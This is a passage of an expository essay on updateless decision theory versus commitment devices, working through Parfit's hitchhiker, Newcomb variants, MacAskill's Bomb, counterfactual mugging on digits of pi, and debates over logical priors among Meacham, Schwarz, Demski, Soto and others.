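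Meacham rejects what he calls the Binding Principle, the general claim that a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He argues that an agent who can bind herself has more options and so faces a different problem. The reply that Eve would have been fine if she could have bound herself is therefore only about some other situation. He accepts that we couldn't blame a theory for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding, but at least one theory can avoid Eve's bad result without it.

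He calls it cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem that the agent could ever face. The agent ranks these strategies by its initial beliefs and initial utilities, so that the value of a strategy S is

sum over w of [ ic(w : S) × iu(w) ],

where ic(w : S) is the initial probability of the possible world w on the supposition that the agent follows S, and iu(w) is the initial utility of that world. The agent then does whatever the best strategy prescribes for the problem in front of it.

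To apply this to the traveller who wakes up in town, suppose his initial beliefs gave a one-in-a-million chance that he would need such a rescue from a driver who predicts with 99% accuracy. Compare two strategies that differ only in whether he pays after being driven to town. For someone who needs the rescue, paying is better by $990,000 − $10,990 = $979,010, so the paying strategy is better overall by about 98 cents. If the chance were smaller, the advantage would shrink but never reverse. He should therefore pay, even though he never foresaw the situation. Meacham points out that the theory requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment, which distinguishes it from McClennen's resolute choice.

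Several people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by their initial beliefs when they now have better ones. He replied that this begs the question if "reasonable" means having the highest expected utility by present beliefs, since that assumes the standard theory. If it means what cohesive decision theory prescribes, an agent who follows the theory is already being reasonable. He thinks we should judge the theory by whether its advice is intuitively right. His reply answers the charge of incoherence, but it won't persuade someone who finds it intuitive that the traveller should keep his money.

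Some of the theory's advice is also unattractive. Meacham's own example is an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the theory she should go, whereas a sophisticated chooser would stay at home. The strategy's high value, like that of the resolute chooser's plan, depends on the assumption that her later self will follow it. The theory also needs an account of which beliefs count as initial. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first beliefs a person ever had, and prefers something like the beliefs a person ought to have with no evidence.

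Meacham objects to the Binding Principle because it excuses the theory the hitchhiker followed, even though the hitchhiker could have survived without a contract by following another theory. This objection doesn't refute the claim that a lack of commitment power explains the hitchhiker's loss, since a contract would still have saved him.

### Paying as the rational act

Yudkowsky and Soares go further than Easwaran and hold that the traveller in town is rational to pay. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, an FDT agent in town reasons that paying costs $1,000, but that if it did not pay, the driver would probably have left it in the desert, which is worse. The agent believes that the driver's forecast depends on what its own decision procedure recommends, not that paying changes the past.

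An agent can reason like this without being updateless. Arbital gives the example of a timeless agent, which accepts that it is in town but still pays. It judges refusal by imagining that its algorithm had output "refuse", in which case it would have died in the desert. The hitchhiker's case therefore supports the claim that an agent should take account of how others predict it, but doesn't show that the agent has to judge policies by its prior.

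One argument for paying starts from the fact that followers of CDT would bind themselves if they could. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though you had. Binding takes foresight and can use up resources, and they call reliance on it "inelegant, expensive, and impractical". They admit that this argument depends on results. If people got more of what they wanted by tying themselves down or blindfolding themselves, Yudkowsky and Soares would plausibly recommend that instead. By that standard, they would have to recommend the contract to an agent whose driver sometimes misjudges honest people.

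Another argument considers agents that can rewrite themselves. Under CDT, the traveller in the desert should turn himself into someone who pays, because the change will cause the driver to rescue him. A rule about this driver is enough for this one encounter. But an agent that expects many such encounters, and can't foresee their details, does better to adopt a general rule of acting as it would have wanted to bind itself to act. So we should expect capable agents that start with CDT or EDT, and can alter themselves, to end up acting much like updateless agents. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a theory is not a strong candidate for the correct one if following it means abandoning it as soon as possible.

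The prediction about capable agents is more secure than this inference. Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, accept that rational advice can change over time in this way. Parfit argued that the self-interest theory does not fail by its own standard when it implies that people should become disposed to act against their interests. Under the theory, their aim is to make their lives go well, and being rational is not a separate aim. If acting rationally would leave the traveller in the desert, the theory implies that he should make himself act irrationally. Causal decision theorists can defend their theory's advice in the same way.

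The two sides agree about the dollar amounts but disagree about whether to judge a rule by the traveller's beliefs in the desert or by his beliefs in town. The best rule is to pay in town by the earlier beliefs, and to keep the money by the later ones. A defender of CDT who insists on the later beliefs is assuming CDT's own standard, and a defender of updatelessness who insists on the earlier ones is likewise assuming his. The argument from rewriting doesn't settle this, because it gives a CDT agent a reason to become updateless only while that can still do some good, and it is too late for a traveller who wakes up in town.

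### Reasons that apply without a past commitment

Someone who now thinks in terms of CDT or EDT could come to act updatelessly for at least four reasons. One is the general commitment, which doesn't apply to the traveller who never made it. Even for someone who did, it works only on what he learns afterwards, because he commits to the policies that look best given what he already knows.

The traveller knows that he is safe, but he might also care how he fares in other possible worlds, where the driver is reading his diary. If his choice in town is correlated with her prediction in those worlds, he has a reason to pay. This reason requires no past commitment, but it applies only to people who care about those worlds. Someone who cares only about what actually happens to him can accept every step of this argument and still refuse to pay.

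The traveller might also pay because he is unsure of his own situation. A driver who predicts extremely well might do so by simulating the traveller as he wakes up in town. If the traveller thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that he is in the simulation, his position is like that of the blindfolded passenger, and he pays even if he follows CDT. He needs no past commitment for this either. However, this reason requires the simulated traveller to care about what happens to the real one, and it disappears if the driver only read a diary. Someone who pays for this reason is an updateful agent who doubts where he is, whereas the traveller in the original case knows that he has arrived.

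Finally, he might become updateless because he has rejected the alternatives. He might give up CDT over Newcomb's problem, and EDT because a blackmailer who predicts well can exploit it. He might also distrust every theory that requires him to estimate how likely he was to find himself in one situation rather than another. There is no agreed method for making that estimate, and trying to make it can lead people into bets they are sure to lose. An updateless agent can avoid the estimate because it doesn't update on where it finds itself.

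Of the four reasons, only this one supports paying regardless of what the traveller committed to, what he thinks of other possible worlds, or how sure he is that he is in town. But he still has to choose a prior. If he judges policies by beliefs that already include his arrival, keeping the money is best, unless he also imagines refusal in the way the timeless agent does. To reach the updateless answer, he must set aside some of what he knows, and the failures of CDT and EDT do not establish how much.

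## Looking inside Newcomb's box after the prediction is made

A follower of CDT would say that the hitchhiker had to bind himself before the driver made her forecast. A follower of EDT can see value in binding itself even after the forecast, as long as it hasn't yet learned what the forecast was. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows the difference.

An agent faces an open box that holds $1,000 and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take only the closed box or both boxes. Earlier, a predictor who is right 99% of the time forecast the agent's choice, and she put the million in the closed box only if she expected the agent to take that box alone.

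A follower of EDT treats its own choice as evidence about the forecast. Taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 to it, and taking both is worth

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000,

so it takes one box. A follower of CDT reasons that its choice can't change what is already in the box. If p is the probability that the box is full, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. It therefore takes both. Since it knows this about itself, it gives the closed box only a 1% chance of being full, and it too expects $11,000 from taking both.

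### A free look that the predictor expected

Suppose someone offers to open the closed box before the agent chooses, a case Schwarz calls Newcomb Revelation. The predictor knew about the offer and took the agent's response into account. To make her rule precise, suppose she fills the box if she predicts either that the agent will decline to look and take one box, or that it will look and would leave the $1,000 behind if it saw the million.

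Once a follower of EDT has looked inside the box, it can learn nothing more about the prediction from its own choice. If it sees the million, it can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one. If it sees an empty box, it can get $1,000 by taking both or nothing by taking only the empty one. It therefore takes both boxes either way, and the predictor almost always foresees this. Its expected payoff is $11,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't, so it would pay up to $979,000 to keep the box closed.

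Good's formula gives a very different result. An agent that is sure it will decline the look and take one box gives the closed box a 99% chance of being full. If we put that number into the formula, looking is worth

0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000,

which is $1,000 more than not looking. As Schwarz explains, the proof needs each possible answer to be as likely if the agent looks as if it doesn't. Under EDT that condition fails here. The box has a 1% chance of being empty if the agent takes it without looking and a 99% chance if the agent looks.

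The figure of $991,000 would be correct if the predictor had not foreseen the look. She would have filled the box because she expected the agent to take it unopened, and the agent could then look and take the extra $1,000 as well. A secret look would therefore leave the agent better off than not looking. But it would require a predictor who can forecast the agent's choice of boxes and yet has no idea that the agent might look first.

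A follower of CDT takes both boxes whether or not it looks, so the information is worth nothing to it. This indifference doesn't make it better off, because looking would reduce an EDT follower's expected payoff to $11,000, and a CDT follower expects only that amount even without looking.

An agent that follows EDT and refuses to look is in an awkward position, because it takes one box while knowing that it would take both whatever it saw inside. In *Preference Reflection*, Schwarz presents this as an argument for taking both. A friend who had seen inside the closed box would advise taking both whatever she saw, and the agent can work that out without asking her. Schwarz finds the argument persuasive, but a defender of EDT can reply that most people who follow the friend's advice find the closed box empty. Before the agent looks, a policy of taking both boxes whatever is inside is worth $11,000,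 while a policy of always taking one is worth $990,000. As in the hitchhiker's case, Ahmed and Salow's Conditionality holds and Equivalence fails, because the agent won't carry out the better policy after looking.

### Transparent boxes

If both boxes are transparent, the agent can't refuse to look. Gary Drescher proposed this version, which Yudkowsky and Soares regard as equivalent to the hitchhiker's case. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are reacting to the wording. The box story draws attention to the money left behind, while the hitchhiker's story emphasizes death in the desert and betraying someone who saved your life.

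The predictor's rule needs care here. Suppose she simply filled the box if she expected the agent to take one box. An agent could then decide to take one box only if the million is missing, which would make every forecast wrong. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, avoid the problem by having her predict what the agent would do on seeing a full box. She can be right about that even if the agent never sees one. The agent then has four policies:

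| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box | Takes both | $990,010 |
| Takes one box | Takes one box | $990,000 |
| Takes both | Takes both | $11,000 |
| Takes both | Takes one box | $10,010 |

An updateless agent follows the first policy. It leaves the $1,000 behind when it sees the million, but takes the $1,000 if the predictor has wrongly left the other box empty. Seeing the contents raises its expected payoff by $10 from the $990,000 it would expect with closed boxes. Free information is again valuable, as we would expect from Good's theorem.

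MacDermott and colleagues compare updateful and updateless versions of three theories: EDT, CDT and FDT. With transparent boxes, all three updateful versions take both boxes, and all three updateless versions, including CDT's, take one. In their model, the agent's decision rule is in place before the forecast and influences it, so even an agent that cares only about causal effects has a reason to prefer a rule of taking one box. Ranking whole policies isn't enough if the agent still counts the visible million as settled, because every policy would then start from a full box and the best ones would take the extra $1,000.

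The updateful version of FDT differs from the timeless agent that accepted it was in town and still paid the driver. When the timeless agent imagines refusing, it sets aside what it can see. The updateful agent that MacDermott and colleagues describe keeps what it has seen fixed, so it pictures itself with both the million and the $1,000.

### When the binding device arrives

We can now offer the agent a device at different moments. Suppose the boxes are closed, the agent will certainly look before choosing, and the predictor uses the rule for transparent boxes. The agent may first deposit $1,001 with a lawyer, who will return it unless the agent takes both boxes after seeing the million. Taking both would then leave the agent $1 worse off than taking one. Suppose also that the predictor forecasts whether the agent will make the deposit. The value of making it is then:

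| When the agent gets the offer | By EDT | By CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | +$979,010 | +$979,010 |
| After the forecast, before the look | +$979,010 | −$10 |
| After seeing the million | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

Under both theories, the agent should make the deposit before the forecast, because it will cause the predictor to fill the box. The deposit raises the agent's expected payoff from $11,000 to $990,010.

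Once the prediction is made, the deposit can no longer cause the closed box to be filled. A follower of CDT that hasn't seen inside the box gives it a 1% chance of being full, in which case the deposit would cost the agent the extra $1,000, so it declines. A follower of EDT in the same position accepts, because making the deposit is still strong evidence that the box is full. If they have already seen the million, neither needs that evidence, and both decline. If they see an empty box, the deposit makes no difference. An updateless agent that sees the million leaves the $1,000 behind whether or not it was ever offered a commitment device.

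The middle row of the table is a problem for the claim that these losses come from missing commitment power. Both agents can commit at that point, with the same sums at stake, but only the follower of EDT makes the deposit. The follower of CDT does not, and expects $11,000. For commitment to help, the offer has to come early enough, and the agent has to follow a theory that recommends accepting it. The claim therefore holds for a follower of EDT until the look, but for a follower of CDT only until the forecast. The look has nothing to do with the CDT follower's loss.

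This also limits the Binding Principle's excuse for agents who can't bind themselves. A CDT agent who gets the offer after the forecast can bind itself and still does badly. The principle could excuse CDT only if we specified that the agent had no binding device before the forecast. Causal decision theorists usually reply instead that the predictor rewards irrationality, so it is no surprise that irrational people get rich. Meacham grants that this reply is consistent but doesn't find it a satisfying answer to why causal decision theorists aren't rich themselves.

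Committing before the prediction is also useless if the forecast doesn't depend on anything the commitment could change. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill (2019) imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. He argues that functional decision theory (FDT) would recommend taking both boxes, because the predictor isn't running anything like the agent's decision procedure, and that this undercuts the theory's original appeal. Several commenters replied that taking both is the right answer. An English agent who bound himself to take one box would still be English, so the predictor would still leave the box empty. In this case FDT recommends the same choice that a follower of causal decision theory would have wanted to commit to in advance.

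### Son-of-CDT

A computer program can bind itself by rewriting its own code. If a program that follows CDT expects to face Newcomb's problem, it should write a successor that takes one box. This successor is called a Son-of-CDT, and Yudkowsky thought the great commitment would produce one too. According to Arbital's *Son of CDT*, the successor treats the moment of its creation as special, so it takes one box if the predictor examined the successor itself, but both if she examined the original program and worked out what the successor would do.

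Suppose, for example, that the program rewrites itself on Monday and will face two predictors on Wednesday, one who copied its code on Sunday and one who will copy it on Tuesday. The program adopts a rule of taking only one box from Tuesday's predictor, because the rule causes her to fill that box. The same rule for Sunday's predictor would have no effect on her prediction and would give up $1,000, so the program writes an exception for her. She foresees the exception and leaves her box empty. The rewritten program can expect $990,000 from Tuesday's predictor and $11,000 from Sunday's, or $1,001,000 in total, whereas an updateless agent can expect $1,980,000.

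Arbital notes that the exception will persist in any further programs the successor writes, with the same date, because the successor has no reason to remove it.

Anyone who has the original code can exploit this exception. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a blackmailer who uses an agent's original code to predict whether it will give in. The agent could rewrite itself to refuse all such demands. But the blackmailer already has the code, so under CDT the rewriting can't influence his forecast, and it could leave the agent worse off if he makes the threat anyway. The agent therefore stays open to blackmail. Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that captures different reasoning, in which the blackmailer has to work out whether an agent with this code would rewrite itself, and he will reach whatever conclusion the agent reaches now. If the agent decides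 to rewrite itself, he will have foreseen that and not blackmailed it.

They add that EDT has a similar instability. The table above suggests that it lies in how an EDT agent that rewrites itself treats old forecasts. The agent will take account of a forecast only if it didn't know what the forecast was when it rewrote itself. Its cut-off therefore depends on what it knew at that time, while the cut-off for Son-of-CDT depends on the date.

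### Bomb

An updateless agent has no cut-off of either kind, and MacAskill devised a case called Bomb to show the consequence. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left is free, but it contains a bomb that will burn him slowly to death if he takes it. A long-dead predictor simulated him to see which box he would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that he would take Right, and otherwise left it empty. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right, and nobody will ever predict his choices again.

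CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 to take Right, but FDT recommends taking Left. Let D be the sum of money that would be as bad to lose as burning to death. Someone whose policy is to take Left even if he sees a bomb will almost certainly find the box empty, so his policy has an expected cost of D divided by a trillion trillion. The policy of taking Right on seeing a bomb costs about $100. FDT therefore favors taking Left unless D is more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

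Here too, looking makes the man worse off. If he followed EDT and could keep his eyes shut, and the predictor had taken that into account, he would take Left and almost certainly find it empty. He would pay nearly $100 to be blindfolded.

MacAskill's objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, someone who knows the state of the world and exactly what each act will bring him should choose the act that gives him the most utility. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must respect this, and he finds FDT's advice in Bomb much less plausible than the worst advice of its rivals.

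Several commenters replied that the principle also forbids paying the driver in town, and that people who always followed it couldn't make credible promises. Both points are correct, but paying the driver is easier to accept than taking Left in Bomb. The hitchhiker is alive because he is someone who pays, and the agent who leaves $1,000 behind has a million in front of it for a similar reason. The man who sees the bomb has gained nothing from being someone who takes Left, because that policy benefits only people who find the box empty.

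Abram Demski, who works on updateless decision theory, defended the verdict by the theory's own standard, which is expected utility according to the prior. The description of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate, so it implies that other outcomes were possible. Demski thinks anyone who states a decision problem should be able to say how agents would predictably come to face it, and that we should judge a policy by how it does across that whole process. The odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who takes Left does better than someone who takes Right. Demski compares objecting that someone who takes Left burns in the remaining case to criticising a good bet because it lost.

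MacAskill replied that expected utility by the prior is the wrong standard. Suppose someone thought he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tasted both and found he prefers hummus. By his prior, avocado was the better choice, yet he should obviously have hummus. Demski answered that an updateless agent would have hummus too, because the best policy by its prior is to choose whichever sandwich it turns out to prefer. An updateless agent acts differently from one that updates only when its response to a piece of news affects what happens if the news is different. This answers the sandwich example, but it gives no independent reason to prefer the prior in Bomb, where the prior and the updated beliefs favor different acts.

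Schwarz, who had reviewed the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal, had already rejected FDT on similar grounds. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he calls its recommendations "insane" in several cases, including the transparent boxes. In one case, a person can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and nothing like this will ever happen again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz answers that this person is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

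Schwarz also disputes the claim that followers of functional decision theory (FDT) do better. If we compare people who see the same thing in the transparent boxes, those who take both always leave with $1,000 more. Followers of FDT come out ahead only if we count how often each kind of person gets to see a million. Even then, the result depends on the predictor. In Schwarz's case Newcomb's Revenge, the predictor gives the million to people disposed to take both boxes.

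Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to fair problems, in which the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the problem at hand. Schwarz replies that a follower of CDT will not count Newcomb's problem as fair, because its outcome also depends on what is in the box, which the agent can't control. Comparing choices made with and without a piece of information, as I. J. Good does, doesn't settle the dispute either, because the two sides would average over different sets of cases.

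In another of Schwarz's examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, the son would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends having children, even though he already exists. According to Schwarz, followers of FDT do not do better here in any sense, even statistically. One commenter objected that the story is inconsistent, because each father would need the same reason as his son. But that objection assumes that every father certainly made the same choice, and Schwarz said only that it was likely.

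### Whether a commitment would have led to the same box

Before the predictor ran her simulation, CDT would have recommended that the man bind himself to take Left, if D is below the limit and the device costs less than he can expect to save. Once bound, he would burn to death in one case in a trillion trillion, as the updateless agent does. Bomb is therefore an objection to the claim that someone who never bound himself should still carry out the policy of taking Left, not to the policy itself.

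MacAskill can accept much of this. He suggests applying CDT to everything we might evaluate, including acts, rules and characters. As in Easwaran's account of the hitchhiker, it could then be right to become someone who takes Left but wrong to take Left. But he rejects the inference from the best disposition to the right act, which an updateless agent without a commitment device relies on.

The description of Bomb also does not specify what the simulated man saw. If he saw an empty box, he took Left, as anyone would, and the real man's response to a bomb did not affect the forecast. An updateless agent would then pay the $100 like everyone else. The case is difficult only if the simulated man saw a bomb too.

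In that version, the man can't tell whether he is real or simulated. One commenter argued that he should take Left because he is almost certainly in the simulation. But how likely that is depends on what he expects to do. Suppose he counts each sight of the bomb as equally likely to be his own. If he expects to take Left, he should think he is almost certainly simulated, because a man who takes Left almost never sees a bomb outside the simulation. Taking Left then saves the real man $100. If he expects to take Right, he should think he has an even chance of being real, because both the simulated man and the real man see a bomb. Taking Left would then be a terrible gamble. So even if he follows CDT and cares about the real man, he will do whatever he expected to do.

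Another commenter thought that a selfish man should take Right in any case. If he is in the simulation, it will end as soon as he chooses, so his choice doesn't matter to him. If he is real, taking Left will kill him. An updateless agent can't reason like this, because its preferences are about how the whole world goes and give no special weight to whichever copy it happens to be. The commenter saw this as a problem for applying the theory to humans, who plausibly do care about themselves in this way, but not for building an AI, which needn't have such preferences.

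Someone replied that even a selfish man would want to bind himself to take Left before opening his eyes, so what looks like a mistake in the theory is only his failure to make a useful commitment. The first commenter agreed that the commitment would be useful, but pointed out that the man hadn't made it and that, given his values, it was now rational for him to take Right. The other accepted this. A commitment device would have made such a man take Left, a choice his own reasons no longer support once he sees the bomb.

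## A bet on a digit of pi, where no earlier self need have been ignorant

The man who sees the bomb was once ignorant of it, so he could have committed himself before he saw it. To separate updatelessness from commitment, we need an agent that has always had the information. Mathematical facts make this possible, because a fast enough agent can work them out without observing anything.

Suppose a reliable predictor offers a bet on a distant digit of pi, say the trillionth. If it is odd, he asks the agent for $100. If it is even, he pays the agent $1,000, but only if it would have paid him had the digit been odd. This is counterfactual mugging with a digit in place of the coin, so an agent that gives odd and even the same probability again values the policy of paying at $450. (With the coin, an earlier self could have committed before the toss.)

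Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, described a bet of this kind in which the predictor already knows the digit. If the digit is even, the predictor has to work out what the agent would do if it were odd, even though mathematics rules that out. To do this, he edits a copy of the agent's program so that it calculates the digit as odd, and then runs the copy. A commenter objected that there is no objective answer to what someone would do if 1 were even, so the result would depend on how the predictor had written his own code.

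Another comment pointed out that an agent facing such a predictor can't trust its own calculation. If it calculates "odd", either the digit is odd or the agent is the edited copy. If it thinks these are equally likely and cares about the original's money, paying is still worth $450 to it. But in that case it pays because it doubts its calculation, and an updateful agent would do the same.

We can avoid both problems by having the predictor make his forecast before he computes the digit. He reads the agent's code and predicts what it will do if the digit turns out to be odd.

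### Why no device helps an agent that has always known

An updateful agent that needs a week to compute the digit is in the same position as one facing the coin toss. Learning the digit costs it $450 in expectation, and it would avoid the whole loss if, before the week was over, it used a device that bound it to pay.

Suppose the digit is odd and the agent is so fast that it has known this for as long as it has existed. At every moment, binding itself to pay would have lost it $100, so it will turn down a free commitment device no matter how early we offer it. Secrecy doesn't help it either, because a predictor who mistook it for an agent that would pay would give it $1,000 only if the digit were even.

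(If the digit were even, the fast agent would happily bind itself to pay on odd, since it would never have to. But the predictor wants to know what it will do if the digit is odd, and in that case it will know this and decline the device.)

The agent must also have known all along which digit the predictor would ask about. Nesov notes that if we treat the digit's position as random, the bet becomes exactly like a coin toss. Even an agent that knows every digit of pi is then unsure whether the predictor will pick an odd one, so it has a reason to commit before he picks. Over many such bets, paying will also make it richer, because about half of the digits will be even.

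*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024; UDT is updateless decision theory) removes this averaging by having the predictor return every week with the same bet on the same digit. An updateless agent whose prior gives odd and even equal weight keeps paying forever. After a hundred weeks it has paid $10,000, and it will never get anything back. Demski expects many readers who would pay once to feel by then that they are wasting money on a world that isn't real.

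Someone who blames missing commitment power for such losses can reply that the fast agent hasn't lost anything. It keeps its $100 and never expected more, while the updateless agent ends up poorer. So the bet shows that updatelessness does something no commitment device could do for an agent that acts on its own beliefs, but not that this is worth doing. We can call the refusal a mistake only if we judge it by beliefs on which the digit could still be even.

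### A prior on which the digit is still open

Those beliefs don't have to be evenly balanced. If the prior gives q to the digit being odd, paying is worth

(1 − q) × $1,000 − q × $100 = $1,000 − $1,100q,

which is positive as long as q is below 10/11. An updateless agent will therefore pay if its prior gives more than a one-in-eleven chance to something that is mathematically false.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) observe in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that the dominant theories of rational choice assume logical omniscience, meaning that an agent can carry out every relevant computation. Such an agent gives the true digit of pi a probability of 1 before it has any evidence.

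Meacham's cohesive decision theory recommended that the hitchhiker pay even if he woke up in town, but it recommends against paying here, because it ranks strategies by how they do across possible worlds and the digit is odd in all of them. For the same reason, the agent, unlike the hitchhiker, can't pay out of concern for how it fares in other possible worlds.

*A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains why being unsure which mathematical theory is true is not enough to keep an agent ignorant of the later digits of pi. A universal inductor spreads its probability over many theories and favours simple ones. A short program can generate the digits of pi, whereas a sequence that matches pi for a long time and then departs from it needs a much longer description. A powerful universal inductor that has seen the early digits will therefore predict the later ones correctly,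 even if it doesn't know that it is dealing with arithmetic.

The agent needs to be uncertain about the results of calculations. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) provides an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about the outputs of long computations, and refines these probabilities over time. Early on, the algorithm can treat a distant digit of pi much like a coin toss, and later it gives the correct answer a probability close to 1.

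Demski used this algorithm in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). At an early stage, the agent chooses a policy that determines how it will use what it learns by a much later stage. In one of his examples, the early stage's number is the logarithm of the later stage's number. With base-2 logarithms, the agent would choose its policy for stage 1,048,576 at stage 20. The agent pays whenever the digit is too hard to compute by the early stage.

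The result therefore depends on how early the agent chooses its policy. An agent that chooses earlier will also pay when the digit is easier to compute, but it relies on cruder beliefs, which give weight to many possibilities that a little more thought would rule out. Demski calls the method a dirty hack because it has no rule for where to set the cut-off.

Richard Ngo suggested letting an even earlier stage decide how to use the early one. Soto replied that extra layers protect the agent from knowing too much, but leave more of its decisions to a very ignorant selector. He thinks the problem has no general solution. An agent can choose before it has taken in enough information or after it has taken in too much, and to find the right moment, it would have to know already which information it wants to respond to.

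### Who gets to choose the prior

One candidate is whoever built the agent. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an AI that can't compute the digit and has to write a successor that can. The successor will face the bet, and any winnings go to the AI that wrote it. The AI chooses only whether the successor will pay. With our payoffs, a successor that pays gives the AI an even chance of winning $1,000 or losing $100, so the AI writes one that pays, even if the digit will be as obvious to the successor as 2 + 2 = 4. On this view, the agent inherits a permanent "logical prior" that records how much its creator cared about each mathematical possibility.

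*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes attempts made in 2013 to construct such a prior, partly based on ideas by Paul Christiano. The agent should pay in the predictor's bet but still compute the digit if someone offers a prize for naming it correctly. The first attempt built theories one statement at a time and rejected any that had a short proof of a contradiction. The process could get stuck when adding either a statement or its negation led to such a proof.

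The version that worked assigns weights to theories such as "ordinary arithmetic, and the billionth digit of pi is even". If the digit is odd, this theory is inconsistent, but the agent can still sample short proofs from it to estimate what it would gain from different actions. The agent also chooses which program to run next rather than which answer to give, so it can run a program that computes and names the digit to win the prize, and one that pays when it faces the predictor's bet. But someone still has to choose the weights, because the method takes them as given.

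The successor argument gives the builder a reason to make an agent that pays, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to pay. If a slower builder made the fast agent, then someone ignorant of the digit could bind it after all, and building it to pay was a commitment device. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that no ignorant builder made. It also implies, oddly, that two agents who know the same mathematics may have to act differently because one of their builders had a better computer.

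*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) contains a theorem about when agents would want to modify themselves. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, which tries to weaken the assumptions, the theorem establishes that a certain kind of updateless agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if it has a coherent prior and is logically omniscient. But a logically omniscient agent is never unsure about a digit of pi, so the theorem doesn't settle whether an agent with limited computing power would want to keep treating the digit as open.

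In the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, its author made another proposal, suggesting that a mathematical fact may work like a coin toss only if it is harder to prove than simple statements about the agent. If the bet depended on whether 1 equals 1, a follower of CDT would have known the answer in advance and wouldn't have committed to paying, so it isn't clear that an updateless agent should pay either. This removes the reason to pay in bets on 2 + 2, but the same reasoning applies to our fast agent, which has always known the trillionth digit and so would never have committed to paying.

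Demski argues that even a prior with the right probability for the digit may give the wrong answer. He imagines a Lizard World whose inhabitants reward agents for being updateful. Suppose an agent's prior includes a 1% chance of being there, and the lizards pay $100,000 to anyone whose policy is to refuse the predictor's bet. Refusing is then worth $1,000 by the prior, while paying is worth 0.99 × $450 = $445.50. So the agent will refuse the predictor on Earth even after learning that it isn't in Lizard World. When we say that updateless agents pay, we assume their priors contain nothing like Lizard World. Yet an agent that has to learn what kind of world it is in needs a broad prior, which will probably contain many such possibilities.

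Demski's essay ends with a dialogue in which an imaginary opponent says that an agent must trust its own prior, since this is the most accurate description of reality it can give. Demski replies that we can expect our later beliefs to be more accurate than our present ones without knowing what they will be. He also asks which prior we should give an AI that shares our values. The opponent answers that we should use our own, and that if we can't tell which of two priors is ours, the AI should find out. Demski points out that the AI would then be updateful about which prior is correct, and that so are we, because we are still working out which prior we endorse.

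Demski considers requiring an agent to judge policies by beliefs that lag behind its current ones but eventually take in every fact. Such an agent might pay the weekly predictor for a while, but it would eventually stop. He does not firmly endorse the requirement. In *Coherent Care*, a more recent essay, he counts the need for a prior as a real drawback of updateless decision theory. One example he gives is the question of which mathematical truths the prior should contain. CDT and EDT avoid this drawback because their advice depends only on what the agent believes when it acts.

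### Soto's trade-off and the regress

In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto argues that an agent faces a trade-off even if it hasn't yet computed the digit and tries to avoid choosing a prior by handling the information carefully. Knowing the digit may help it in many situations, including some it can't foresee. But if it lets its choices depend on the digit, it loses the $450 it could have expected from the predictor. The same trade-off arises for each of the infinitely many other facts it might learn.

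Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then deciding which information to use, because the same problem arises in that decision. Suppose the agent computes the digit, finds that it is odd, and asks itself whether to ignore this in the predictor's bet. Ignoring it would mean paying $100 for nothing, so the agent decides to use it and refuses to pay. Its decision about what to use already depended on the digit. If it would have decided to ignore the digit whatever it turned out to be, then it was updateless about the digit from the start.

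Yudkowsky objects that an updateless agent can safely learn anything. That is compatible with this, because the agent's prior determines how it uses the digit. The regress affects agents that hope to do without such a prior and instead use everything they know to decide what to disregard.

One of Soto's readers proposed that software could detect when it expects information to harm it, and change its policy to do what its ignorant self would have done. Soto answered that this might work for particular priors. An agent that wanted a guarantee for every prior would have to be completely updateless, and so would be stuck with any mistakes in its early beliefs. The proposal also would not help the fast agent, which has no ignorant self to imitate.

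Soto allows an exception for agents that can foresee exactly how they will use a fact. Suppose an agent is certain that the digit will be useful only if the host of a television quiz asks for it. It can commit to computing the digit when the host asks, giving the answer and then forgetting it. It wins the quiz and can still pay the predictor. Or, if it knew that only this predictor would ever reward it for not responding to the digit, it could commit to paying him and use the digit freely everywhere else. But agents rarely know which situations they will face, or even which facts they might come across.

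### Commitments as sets of facts

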